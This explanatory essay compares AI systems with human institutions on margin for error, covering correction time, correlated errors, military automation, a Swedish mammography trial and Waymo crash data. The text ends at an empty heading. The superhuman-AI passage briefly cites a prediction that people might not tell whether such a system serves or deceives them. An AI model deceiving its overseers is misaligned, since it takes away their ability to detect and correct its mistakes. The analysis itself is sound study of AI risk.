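# Whether AI systems leave less margin for error than human decision-making in high-stakes settings

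## What a margin for error is and how to compare people with machines

Organisations increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) make or shape decisions in which a mistake can cause people to lose their liberty, savings or lives. The margin for error in a decision is how large a mistake can grow, or how long it can last, before nobody can prevent or undo the harm. A wrong figure in a draft budget has a wide margin because colleagues will read the draft before any money moves. If the same figure is in a payment order to a foreign bank, there may be only minutes to correct it.

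People make many mistakes, but usually one at a time, in familiar ways, and slowly enough for others to notice. AI systems can make huge numbers of decisions faster than anyone can follow, and it can be hard to find out why they decided as they did. Some people think this leaves less room for correction. Others think machines leave more, since they may make fewer mistakes and can catch human ones. Still others think the design of the surrounding system matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, and some argue that AI far more capable than people would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

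The margin for error is different from accuracy. The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong, while the margin depends on what happens after a wrong decision. Suppose two hospital pharmacies each misread one prescription in a thousand. At one, a nurse checks the dose at the bedside, and at the other, the drug goes straight into a drip. The first has a larger margin for error because the nurse can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. It treats average benchmark accuracy as a measure of what a system can do, and says reliability also requires failures to be detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. It counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person.

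### Correction time and time to harm

Several industries have arrived at nearly the same rule about time. In process plants the term is "process safety time", which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The automotive equivalent is the "fault tolerant time interval". In *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the idea from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, the reaction to a fault has to succeed before that interval ends. Put generally:

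$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

The left side is the correction time, and the right side is the time to harm, which runs from the mistake until its damage becomes irreversible.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, applies the timing condition to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He splits the correction time into detection, logic, signalling, actuator movement and the time the machine needs to settle into a protected state. The timing margin is the time a fault takes to reach an unacceptable state minus the correction time, and it has to be comfortably above zero because both times are estimates. Some beam faults reach an unacceptable state within one or a few turns of the 26.7-kilometre ring. The beam travels at close to the speed of light, so a turn takes about 90 microseconds, and dedicated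 hardware has to detect the fault and extract the beam. This hardware is too slow for the fastest faults, so the collider relies on absorbers and collimators that are already in the beam's way. A system that fails the timing condition can therefore still be safe, but only if the protection was in place before the fault.

Two details of his account matter outside physics. First, the time to harm depends on which harm is meant. A stray beam can knock a magnet out of its superconducting state before it damages any material, so a response may be too late to prevent the first harm but in time to prevent the second. Second, a correction can be mistaken. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), a study of insulin-dosing devices, notes that false alarms bother the patient and can create new hazards when the monitor steps in needlessly.

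*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four factors that affect whether people supervising an AI can intervene in time: the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how much of the system's state operators can see, how attentive they are, and whether they can fix a problem once they find it. The delay largely determines the time to harm, and the other three determine the correction time. The paper's example of a short delay is automated stock trading, a case of tight coupling, in which one event triggers the next with little slack.

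*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the steps of a response as detect, understand, decide and intervene, but adds that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone fully understands the underlying fault. It also distinguishes stopping from repairing, because shutting down the source prevents further damage but does not remove what has already spread to other systems.

### Number, correlation and reversibility

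Besides time, a comparison between people and machines should consider how often each makes errors, how many decisions each makes, whether the errors tend to occur together, and how easily each decision can be reversed. Multiplying the error rate by the number of decisions gives the expected number of errors, but many comparisons leave out correlation and reversibility.

Error correlation is how far two decision-makers tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. It governs how errors bunch. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for it in the setting of a committee vote: if $n$ members have errors with a pairwise correlation of $\gamma$, their vote is only as steady as that of

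$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent members. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten. (Between different AI forecasting models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the figure at 0.77.) At the extreme lies shared failure, one flaw that makes many decisions or many safeguards fail together, which engineers also call common-mode failure. It can cross the walls between organisations under algorithmic monoculture, where many of them rely on the same or very similar models.

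Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a decision's effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email or deleting the database as irreversible. Reversibility has value even before anything goes wrong. *Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives has positive value.

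### A worked example

Suppose the people in an office decide 10,000 cases a day and err independently in 2% of them. They make about 200 errors a day, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the day-to-day swing) of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 14$. Now suppose a machine replaces them. It gets every case right on 99 days in 100 and every case wrong on the other day, and the bad days fall at random.

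| | Human deciders | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 200 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | about 995 |
| Errors on a typical day | about 200 | 0 |
| Worst day in a decade | about 250 | 10,000 |

The machine's error rate is half the human's. If the office can repair each error at a fixed cost, the machine is the better choice, because the total repair cost is half as large and doesn't depend on whether the errors are bunched together.

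That conclusion assumes that errors are repaired in time, which depends partly on how many come at once. Suppose the office can correct 250 cases a day. It will almost always clear a day's human errors within the day or soon after. The machine's bad day takes 40 days to clear, with roughly a one-in-three chance of another bad day before then. If a wrong decision becomes permanent after 30 days, 2,500 of those 10,000 people get no remedy, although every error was repairable when the machine made it.

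Human deciders are usually the better choice when errors cannot be repaired, but irreversibility alone does not make them so. If each error permanently injures one person and has no other effect, the machine still injures half as many people. Humans become the better choice when many errors together do more damage than the same number spread out. Suppose that more than 1,000 wrong decisions in one day would ruin the institution for good. The human office will effectively never make that many by chance, since 1,000 is 57 standard deviations above its daily average. The machine will exceed 1,000 on its first bad day, and its chance of going a whole year without a bad day is $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%.

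Another reason for caution is that the office doesn't know in advance that the machine will fail one day in a hundred. A single day's audit gives a good estimate of the human error rate, but the machine's errors within a day are perfectly correlated, so by the formula above a day of 10,000 decisions counts as one independent observation. The machine has a 37% chance of making no errors in its first hundred days. If the office dismisses its staff because of that record, it gives up the flexibility that Arrow and Fisher valued.

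The machine's total failures are easy to detect, an advantage that a table of averages doesn't show. An inspector who checks ten cases on a bad day will find ten errors, whereas ten cases from the human office contain an error only about 18% of the time. If a check after the first 500 cases stops the machine, the bad day produces 500 errors and leaves 9,500 people waiting for a decision. The long-run average then falls from 100 errors a day to five. If those 500 decisions have not yet taken effect, the bad day may cause only delay. All of this improvement comes from faster correction, since the machine is as likely to fail as before.

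### Four kinds of automated system

Real machines are rarely right or wrong by the day, and "AI" covers systems that go wrong in quite different ways.

Fixed-rule automation applies conditions that someone wrote down in advance. The collider's beam interlock, for example, requests extraction of the beam if a required permission signal disappears. Expert systems, an older form of AI, also belong in this category, and Pan and colleagues point out that people could inspect these systems' inference rules. A long record of safe interlocks provides little evidence about software whose rules nobody wrote.

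Statistical prediction models learn a pattern from past cases and return a label, score or forecast. Researchers have studied their use in bail, credit, tenancy and child-protection decisions. According to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), researchers have found cases where these models replicated bias and invaded privacy, and others where they may improve on biased or inattentive judges. Much of the best evidence in favour of machines comes from settings like these, where there are many similar cases and the question is narrow.

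An AI agent uses software tools to carry out many steps on its own. Recent agents are built on language models, which learn from vast quantities of text. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports remarks by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report. He said that a person sees each of a chatbot's replies, while an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that leading systems excelled at some hard tasks but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

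Evidence about a language model does not carry over even to an agent built on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a model often complies with harmful requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot. Pan and colleagues limit any reliability claim to the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, tool or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects.

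Superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms people at nearly everything that takes thought, is hypothetical, so it has no operating record. Arguments about it extrapolate from weaker systems or reason from first principles. The correction-time condition assumes that detection time has an upper limit, which may not hold for such a system. Williams and Yampolskiy expect that at some point people could no longer tell whether it was serving them or deceiving them. Accident rates for insulin pumps or bail scores cannot confirm or refute that prediction.

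### Which humans to compare with

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that safety engineering always assumes human fallibility. An ideal human judge is therefore not a useful standard for comparison. An ordinary person deciding alone is a poor standard too, because most high-stakes decisions are made in institutions, where colleagues check them, appeals can overturn them and delays can hold them back.

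The choice changes the answer. Add to the office of 10,000 cases a reviewer who looks at every decision and misses 10% of the errors. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the deciders' mistakes, 20 errors a day get through instead of 200, and the human side now beats the unreviewed machine on its average as well as on its worst day. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes out what this depends on. Let $b$ be the chance that the decider errs on a given case and $t$ the chance that the reviewer misses an error there. The share of errors that escape both is

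$$P_{\text{escape}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

where $E$ is the average over cases and the covariance is positive if both people struggle with the same ones. If the cases that defeat the reviewer include every case that defeats the deciders, all 200 errors get through and the review achieves nothing.

Human institutions also make correlated errors. Ghanem cites an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The example of the 2% office assumed independent errors, so it understated how much human error can vary. If its deciders share the same training and the same faulty guidance note, and their errors correlate at only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 141. Tomašev and colleagues describe another weakness,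 the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so steep that juniors do not voice their doubts. Williams and Yampolskiy add practical drift, the slow departure of daily practice from written procedure. Some organisations resist these faults for long periods through redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance, but they are not typical.

The comparison should also place the machine within an institution. With the same independent reviewer checking its work, it would let through ten errors a day on average and 1,000 on its bad day. But the reviewer may not stay independent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt, would raise both figures. It therefore makes sense to compare a human institution with the same institution using AI, including whatever human oversight remains. Human oversight here means any arrangement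 in which a person can review, stop or reverse what the system does.

Delay should be measured the same way for people and machines. It gives colleagues time to object, but an appeal that takes six months comes too late to stop an eviction that takes one. Speed measurements can mislead when they cover different periods. *AIR* (2026), which tests an incident-response system for AI agents, times detection and response within a single step of the agent's work. Figures for ordinary security breaches cover the whole incident and often run from days to months, and the paper warns against comparing the two directly. A fair comparison would measure both from the mistake until the harm is contained.

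## The case that AI leaves less room for correction

The people who argue that AI narrows the margin for error come largely from computer security and defence policy, where a single mistake can do great damage before anyone understands it. They need not claim that machines err more often than people, because their argument is about what happens after an error. It has four premises:

1. Speed: AI systems decide and act faster than people, which shortens the time to harm.
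2. Copying: organisations run the same system at many sites, so a flaw that would stay local in one employee becomes general.
3. Opacity: people struggle to find out why a system decided as it did, which delays the detection of mistakes.
4. Unfamiliarity: AI systems make kinds of mistake that people rarely make, and these slip past checks built for people.

On this view, a machine's mistake is more likely than a person's to become irreversible before anyone corrects it, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

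The argument about speed usually includes a comparison to stock markets, where regulators installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. A commentary in Foreign Policy (2018) points out that battlefields have nothing similar. Copying a model can prolong a flaw as well as spread it across sites. CSET's *AI Accidents*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that organisations may install flawed models on a massive scale before better ones exist and then keep them for decades, much as airlines and stock exchanges still depend on COBOL, a programming language first deployed in 1960. On opacity, MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) observes that even a model's designers may not know which factors drive its decisions. Developers also keep updating models and data, so staff who have learned one version's faults may have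 to learn the next version's.

### Mistakes that nobody expects

The unfamiliarity premise comes mainly from *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, by the security technologist Schneier and the data scientist Sanders (2025). They begin with the safeguards institutions use against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because somebody knew what sort of mistake to expect, or when to expect it. People tend to make mistakes near the limits of their knowledge, and they make more when they are tired. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing.

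Some writers have argued that language models make mistakes seemingly at random across subjects, and that their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. A model might be as likely to write that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong.

Reviewers seldom have time to check everything, so they catch more errors when those errors are concentrated in the cases they check. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases and its staff get 20 wrong, 16 of them among the 100 hardest. A reviewer who checks only those 100 and catches every error there leaves four uncorrected. If a machine instead makes ten errors, spread evenly across the cases, the same review catches about one and leaves about nine. The machine makes half as many errors as the staff, but more than twice as many remain after review.

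Some checks work regardless of the kind of mistake. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, gives the example of a bank teller whose mistake sets off alarms for unusual transactions and exceeded limits. A transfer limit will stop an oversized payment however strange the reasoning behind it. The essay argues that developers leave out such controls when they trust a model to behave well. That danger is real, but it comes from the developers' choice rather than from anything peculiar about the mistakes.

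Schneier and Sanders also conceded that some of the models' odd behavior is more human than it looks. Small changes of wording can change a model's answer, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls. Later research supports this point. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with language models on everyday reasoning questions and found that their answers to individual questions agreed closely, including on pairs of questions that differed by one word. The people's errors were too consistent for inattention or guessing to explain them fully. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models make different kinds of errors in proportions similar to people's, although the order in which material appeared affected models less strongly and less consistently. Similar proportions are weaker evidence than agreement on individual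 questions, since two reasoners can make the same kinds of mistakes on different questions.

AI systems still make strange mistakes, though. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of abstract reasoning with patterns on a grid, includes a model's answer in which part of a cup is shifted by one column, which breaks the shape. A person would be unlikely to leave such an obvious break. For comparison, *ARCANA* shows a human error that is hard to spot, a single missing square in a fish's tail.

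The 2025 description looks too strong for the models of 2026, at least on short reasoning questions, because mistakes spread evenly across all subjects would not match human mistakes item by item. This resemblance to human errors does not show whether models still sound equally sure of right and wrong answers.

Human-like mistakes don't necessarily leave more room for correction. They make it more useful to concentrate checks on the hard cases, but a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. The positive covariance in Ghanem's formula for errors that escape both decider and reviewer represents this effect. By contrast, anyone who looked at the torn cup would probably catch the mistake. Odd mistakes are most dangerous where nobody looks, or where the only check is a procedure designed for something else.

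Models can be unreliable checks on their own and each other's answers. Schneier and Sanders suggested that making a model double-check its work would help to some extent, and that people could ask it the same question many times in slightly different ways. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that different language models made remarkably consistent errors, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that agreed with themselves more when producing and evaluating answers were also more likely to reproduce known medical mistakes, after allowing for their medical knowledge. This pattern appeared when comparing models, but within one model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The correlation doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it is a reason not to take a model's agreement with itself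 as evidence that it is right.

### The military version

In war, unlike in most offices, an opponent can exploit delay. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that tightly coupled systems have little slack, meaning time, visibility and the opportunity for people to intervene. Automation can reduce that slack further by running the whole sequence at machine speed. Leaving the last decision to a person may not restore it. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system had final authority over firing, yet they trusted incorrect signals and shot down two friendly aircraft.

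Competition makes it hard for countries to preserve their margin for error. A military that fights with autonomous systems can react faster than one that waits for people. Its opponent may fear being defeated before its leaders can tell that they are losing. It might respond by automating parts of its nuclear launch process, raising its alert level, giving field commanders authority to launch, or planning to strike first. Each of those steps leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false. Horowitz and colleagues note that faster reactions could be beneficial when one side has them and harmful when both do. A country therefore can't secure its margin for error just by keeping its own decisions slow.

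Opacity is also a bigger problem in nuclear warning, because nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Developers cannot test a warning system against the event it is meant to detect. Years of good performance in peacetime may persuade leaders to trust the system in a crisis, even though they have hardly any evidence that it would work in one.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence against a general claim that automation removes slack. According to former Soviet officers, the Soviet Union designed a system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how automated it was and whether it ever became operational. In Horowitz and colleagues' account, sensors would look for nuclear explosions, and if no order to halt came within a set period, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in a bunker. The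 purpose was to relieve leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would no longer depend on their survival. This would have given them more time, but once active, Perimeter would also have bypassed the normal layers of command. Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether automation makes nuclear war more or less likely overall. They were also writing mainly about rule-based systems, so their cases are better evidence about tight coupling than about models that learn.

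Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, takes a broader view in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expects complex, opaque, new and interactive technologies to produce accidents, and he expects the American military to lose control of some of what it builds. Military superiority doesn't solve this, because deterrence has no effect on accidents. It may even add to the danger, since rivals soon acquire the same technology and may spend less on making it safe.

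Danzig sees "little and declining benefit" in keeping a human in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, explains that most people in combat now get their information from screens, and someone who gets every fact from a machine cannot independently check it. If the software labels construction workers carrying pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers, the operator may have no time to discover the mistake. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, goes further and claims that supervision collapses into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. How often that happens has to be measured, since it cannot be inferred from the mechanism alone.

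Danzig also argues that once people depend on a technology, countering a loss of control may be extremely expensive or impossible. An off switch is of limited use if turning the system off would cause a disaster. He wants designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start.

Danzig's main historical example, the German mobilisation plan of 1914, involves no AI. The plan was so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) groups the three together because each handles information quickly and in bulk by reducing reality to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form. This makes his work hard to use as evidence that AI is worse than what it replaces, because an army or a ministry can be opaque and tightly coupled without any software.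 He also does not treat slowness as safe. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discussed how slow adaptation leaves the national security establishment unprepared for AI.

### Which premises need each other

A simple model shows how the four premises combine. If a flaw causes $r$ wrong decisions a day at each of $k$ sites, and people stop it after $T$ days, the number of wrong decisions is

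$$N = r \times k \times T$$

Speed raises $r$, copying raises $k$, and opacity and unfamiliarity raise the detection time, $T$. Because the three quantities are multiplied together, a very short detection time can offset a lot of speed and copying.

A clerk who misread a rule, got all 20 of each day's cases wrong, and went unnoticed for ten working days would make 200 wrong decisions. Software with the same misreading, handling 2,000 cases a day in each of 50 offices, would make 100,000 wrong decisions a day. The fair comparison is with the 5,000 clerks that the software replaces. If 50 of them each misread some rule for ten days, they would make 10,000 wrong decisions in total, which the software would make in 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. The software would make about 2,100 wrong decisions, fewer than the clerks, if someone stopped it after ten minutes, but a million if nobody noticed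 for ten days.

Copying can also speed up detection, because more people see the same fault. If each of the 50 offices has an independent 5% chance of noticing it on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If the fault is so obscure that each office has only a 0.1% chance, the combined figure is about 5%. Copying is therefore much more dangerous in combination with opacity or unfamiliarity than without them. (The calculation assumes that the office that notices can alert the others, which may not be true when they are separate organisations.)

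Speed alone can leave less room for correction. The fastest beam faults in the Large Hadron Collider develop too quickly for any active response, although the protection system is neither opaque nor copied across the world.

Opacity and unfamiliarity overlap, so an argument that treats them as separate delays to correction may count the same delay twice. People can recognise a plainly wrong answer without knowing how the system reached it, and they can usually stop a system before they understand it. Opacity does the most harm where wrong answers look plausible, or where people are unwilling to stop the system until they know what went wrong.

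All four premises also depend on the harm being hard to undo. If an email filter misfiles a million messages in a second, there is still ample margin for error as long as one command can restore them and nobody needed them in the meantime. A widespread mistake may also leave some margin if people find it at once and can repair every case before the damage becomes permanent.

Whether AI really leaves less room for correction therefore depends on several things that researchers can measure:

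- How long does it take for an automated mistake to cause irreversible harm, and do automatic stops act within that time?
- Do AI systems in different organisations fail on the same cases more often than people who have had the same training?
- Do reviewers catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes than of a colleague's, and does an explanation of the machine's decision help them?
- How many high-stakes decisions can people still reverse by the time they discover a mistake, and how does that number change when a machine takes over from an institution that was itself slow to admit errors?

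## The case that AI makes high-stakes decisions safer

People who think AI makes high-stakes decisions safer point to how often humans get them wrong. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Americans drive around three trillion miles a year, so that rate means about 33,000 deaths annually. No colleague or court can reverse those deaths, so a city that keeps human drivers because machines might fail already has many irreversible mistakes on its roads.

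One argument is that AI can make fewer errors than people, who get tired, hold prejudices and contradict themselves. That would leave fewer mistakes for reviewers, alarms and appeals to catch. Another is that AI's errors are easier to correct. Engineers can test a system on past cases before anyone relies on it, log what it does, replay its failures and repair every copy at once, none of which is possible with ten thousand human drivers.

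Some simple arithmetic shows how much a lower error rate is worth. If a decider errs in a share $e$ of cases and the later safeguards miss a share $m$ of those errors, the share of cases that stay wrong is $e \times m$. Replacing people with a machine reduces it if

$$e_{\text{machine}} \times m_{\text{machine}} < e_{\text{human}} \times m_{\text{human}}$$

If reviewers miss 10% of human errors and a machine makes a fifth as many errors as people, fewer of the machine's errors get past review unless reviewers miss at least half of them. In the earlier example of a reviewer who checked only the hardest cases, the machine lost its advantage because the reviewer missed about 90% of its errors and only 20% of the staff's. The larger the machine's advantage in error rate, the harder it is to lose at the review stage.

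### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, with forecasts from a formula or table built from past cases. The statistical forecasts did at least as well in nearly every study.

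*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared predictions by formulas and experts across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. Formulas kept their advantage even when the experts were experienced. Experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview with the person.

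In many of these studies the two methods were about equal, which is a weaker result than "machines beat experts". The studies also needed outcomes that could be checked later, and a formula can weigh only the facts its designers chose. Meehl illustrated this limit with a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that experts who can override a formula find too many such exceptions and become less accurate. That may well be true on average, but a rare and severe failure can begin with a fact that the formula leaves out, and accuracy on ordinary cases is poor evidence of how well the formula handles such failures.

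Experts err partly because they are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a simple formula fitted to a clinician's own diagnoses was usually more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's rules consistently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency "noise", which they define as unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

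They separate noise from bias with a standard formula:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose an insurer's staff set aside 3,000 dollars too little per claim on average, with a standard deviation of 4,000. In thousands of dollars, their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Software that always sets aside 4,000 dollars too little has a mean squared error of 16, so it is more accurate on individual claims. Over 100 claims, though, the staff fall short by about 300,000 dollars, give or take 40,000, because their scattered errors partly cancel out. The software's identical errors add up to a shortfall of 400,000 dollars.

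Defenders of machines have a good reply to this. Once someone compares the reserves with what the claims actually cost, adding 4,000 dollars to every figure fixes the software completely. Adding 3,000 to the staff's figures leaves all of their noise in place. A consistent mistake can do more damage while it lasts, but it is easier to find and repair. (Language models, whose answers can vary with the wording of a question, have noise too.)

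### Testing on past cases

Before an AI system affects anyone, engineers can test it on more cases than most experts see in a career. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a test of a commercial AI system on four years of breast-screening images from southern Denmark. Of the 272,008 mammograms from 158,732 women, 257,671 were usable. A radiologist who read 10,000 a year would need more than 25 years to read that many. The researchers used biopsy results and two years of follow-up to determine which women had cancer.

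In the same records, the first radiologist to read each image caught 63.7% of the cancers. Adding a second reader and a procedure for settling disagreements raised the figure to 73.9%. The existing system therefore missed about a quarter of the cancers, which is the baseline for judging what a machine might miss.

Replay also lets a hospital test an update before installing it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a program on the same past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. The two versions hardly differed (44.5% and 45.0%) on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. Without this comparison, a hospital might have taken years to learn that the update was better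 at spotting cancers radiologists already found but no better at spotting the ones they missed.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulation, which, unlike a test on past mammograms, had to assume how other people would have reacted to the software.

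### Breast screening in Sweden

Old records also can't show how doctors will work with AI, but MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme, can. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, AI software scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

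This is the comparison the question calls for, between an institution with AI and the same institution without it. It was a severe test because the AI group lost a human safeguard. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. Reading work fell by 44.2%. Even so, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, with no significant increase in false positives.

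The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer are missed. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%. AI met that standard, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18, which means the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

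Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and chance is a less likely explanation for that (p = 0.031). Most of the rise came from the extra cancers found at screening. With the standard group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. But some cancers found at screening would never have made the woman ill, and a detection count includes these along with the dangerous ones. The interval cancers with a worse outlook are more informative about harm. The AI group had 38 larger interval tumours, against 48 in the standard group, and 43 outside the least aggressive subtype, against 59. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only as description and don't claim that AI caused the difference.

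Results from other countries are similar. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and doctors called back about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gain.

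MASAI is good evidence that AI can take over part of a safety check without making it worse. At least one radiologist read every image, so the trial is not evidence for letting AI decide alone. Whether radiologists who rely on AI for years lose some of their skill is a separate question.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which makes them the best-documented case of a machine making life-and-death decisions by itself. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

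| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts every such crash, whoever was to blame. Its figures come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust for time of day, although human drivers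 crash more late at night. The comparison also includes no city that gets much snow.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection were 96% below the human figure, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. A car that brakes in time can still do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that accounts for part of this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven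 cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. The study can't separate out drunk and distracted drivers, but they belong in the comparison if the question is what happens when machines replace a city's current drivers. A sober professional taxi driver would be a harder standard, but nobody publishes the data for that comparison.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund, provides an outside check on Waymo's own numbers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers went through the crash reports by hand and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower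 in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles to go on. Waymo's own injury figure of 82% is almost the same as the institute's, although the two analyses used different methods and periods.

Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* looked at 45 serious crashes one by one. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure, not from the driving software.

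### How many miles are enough

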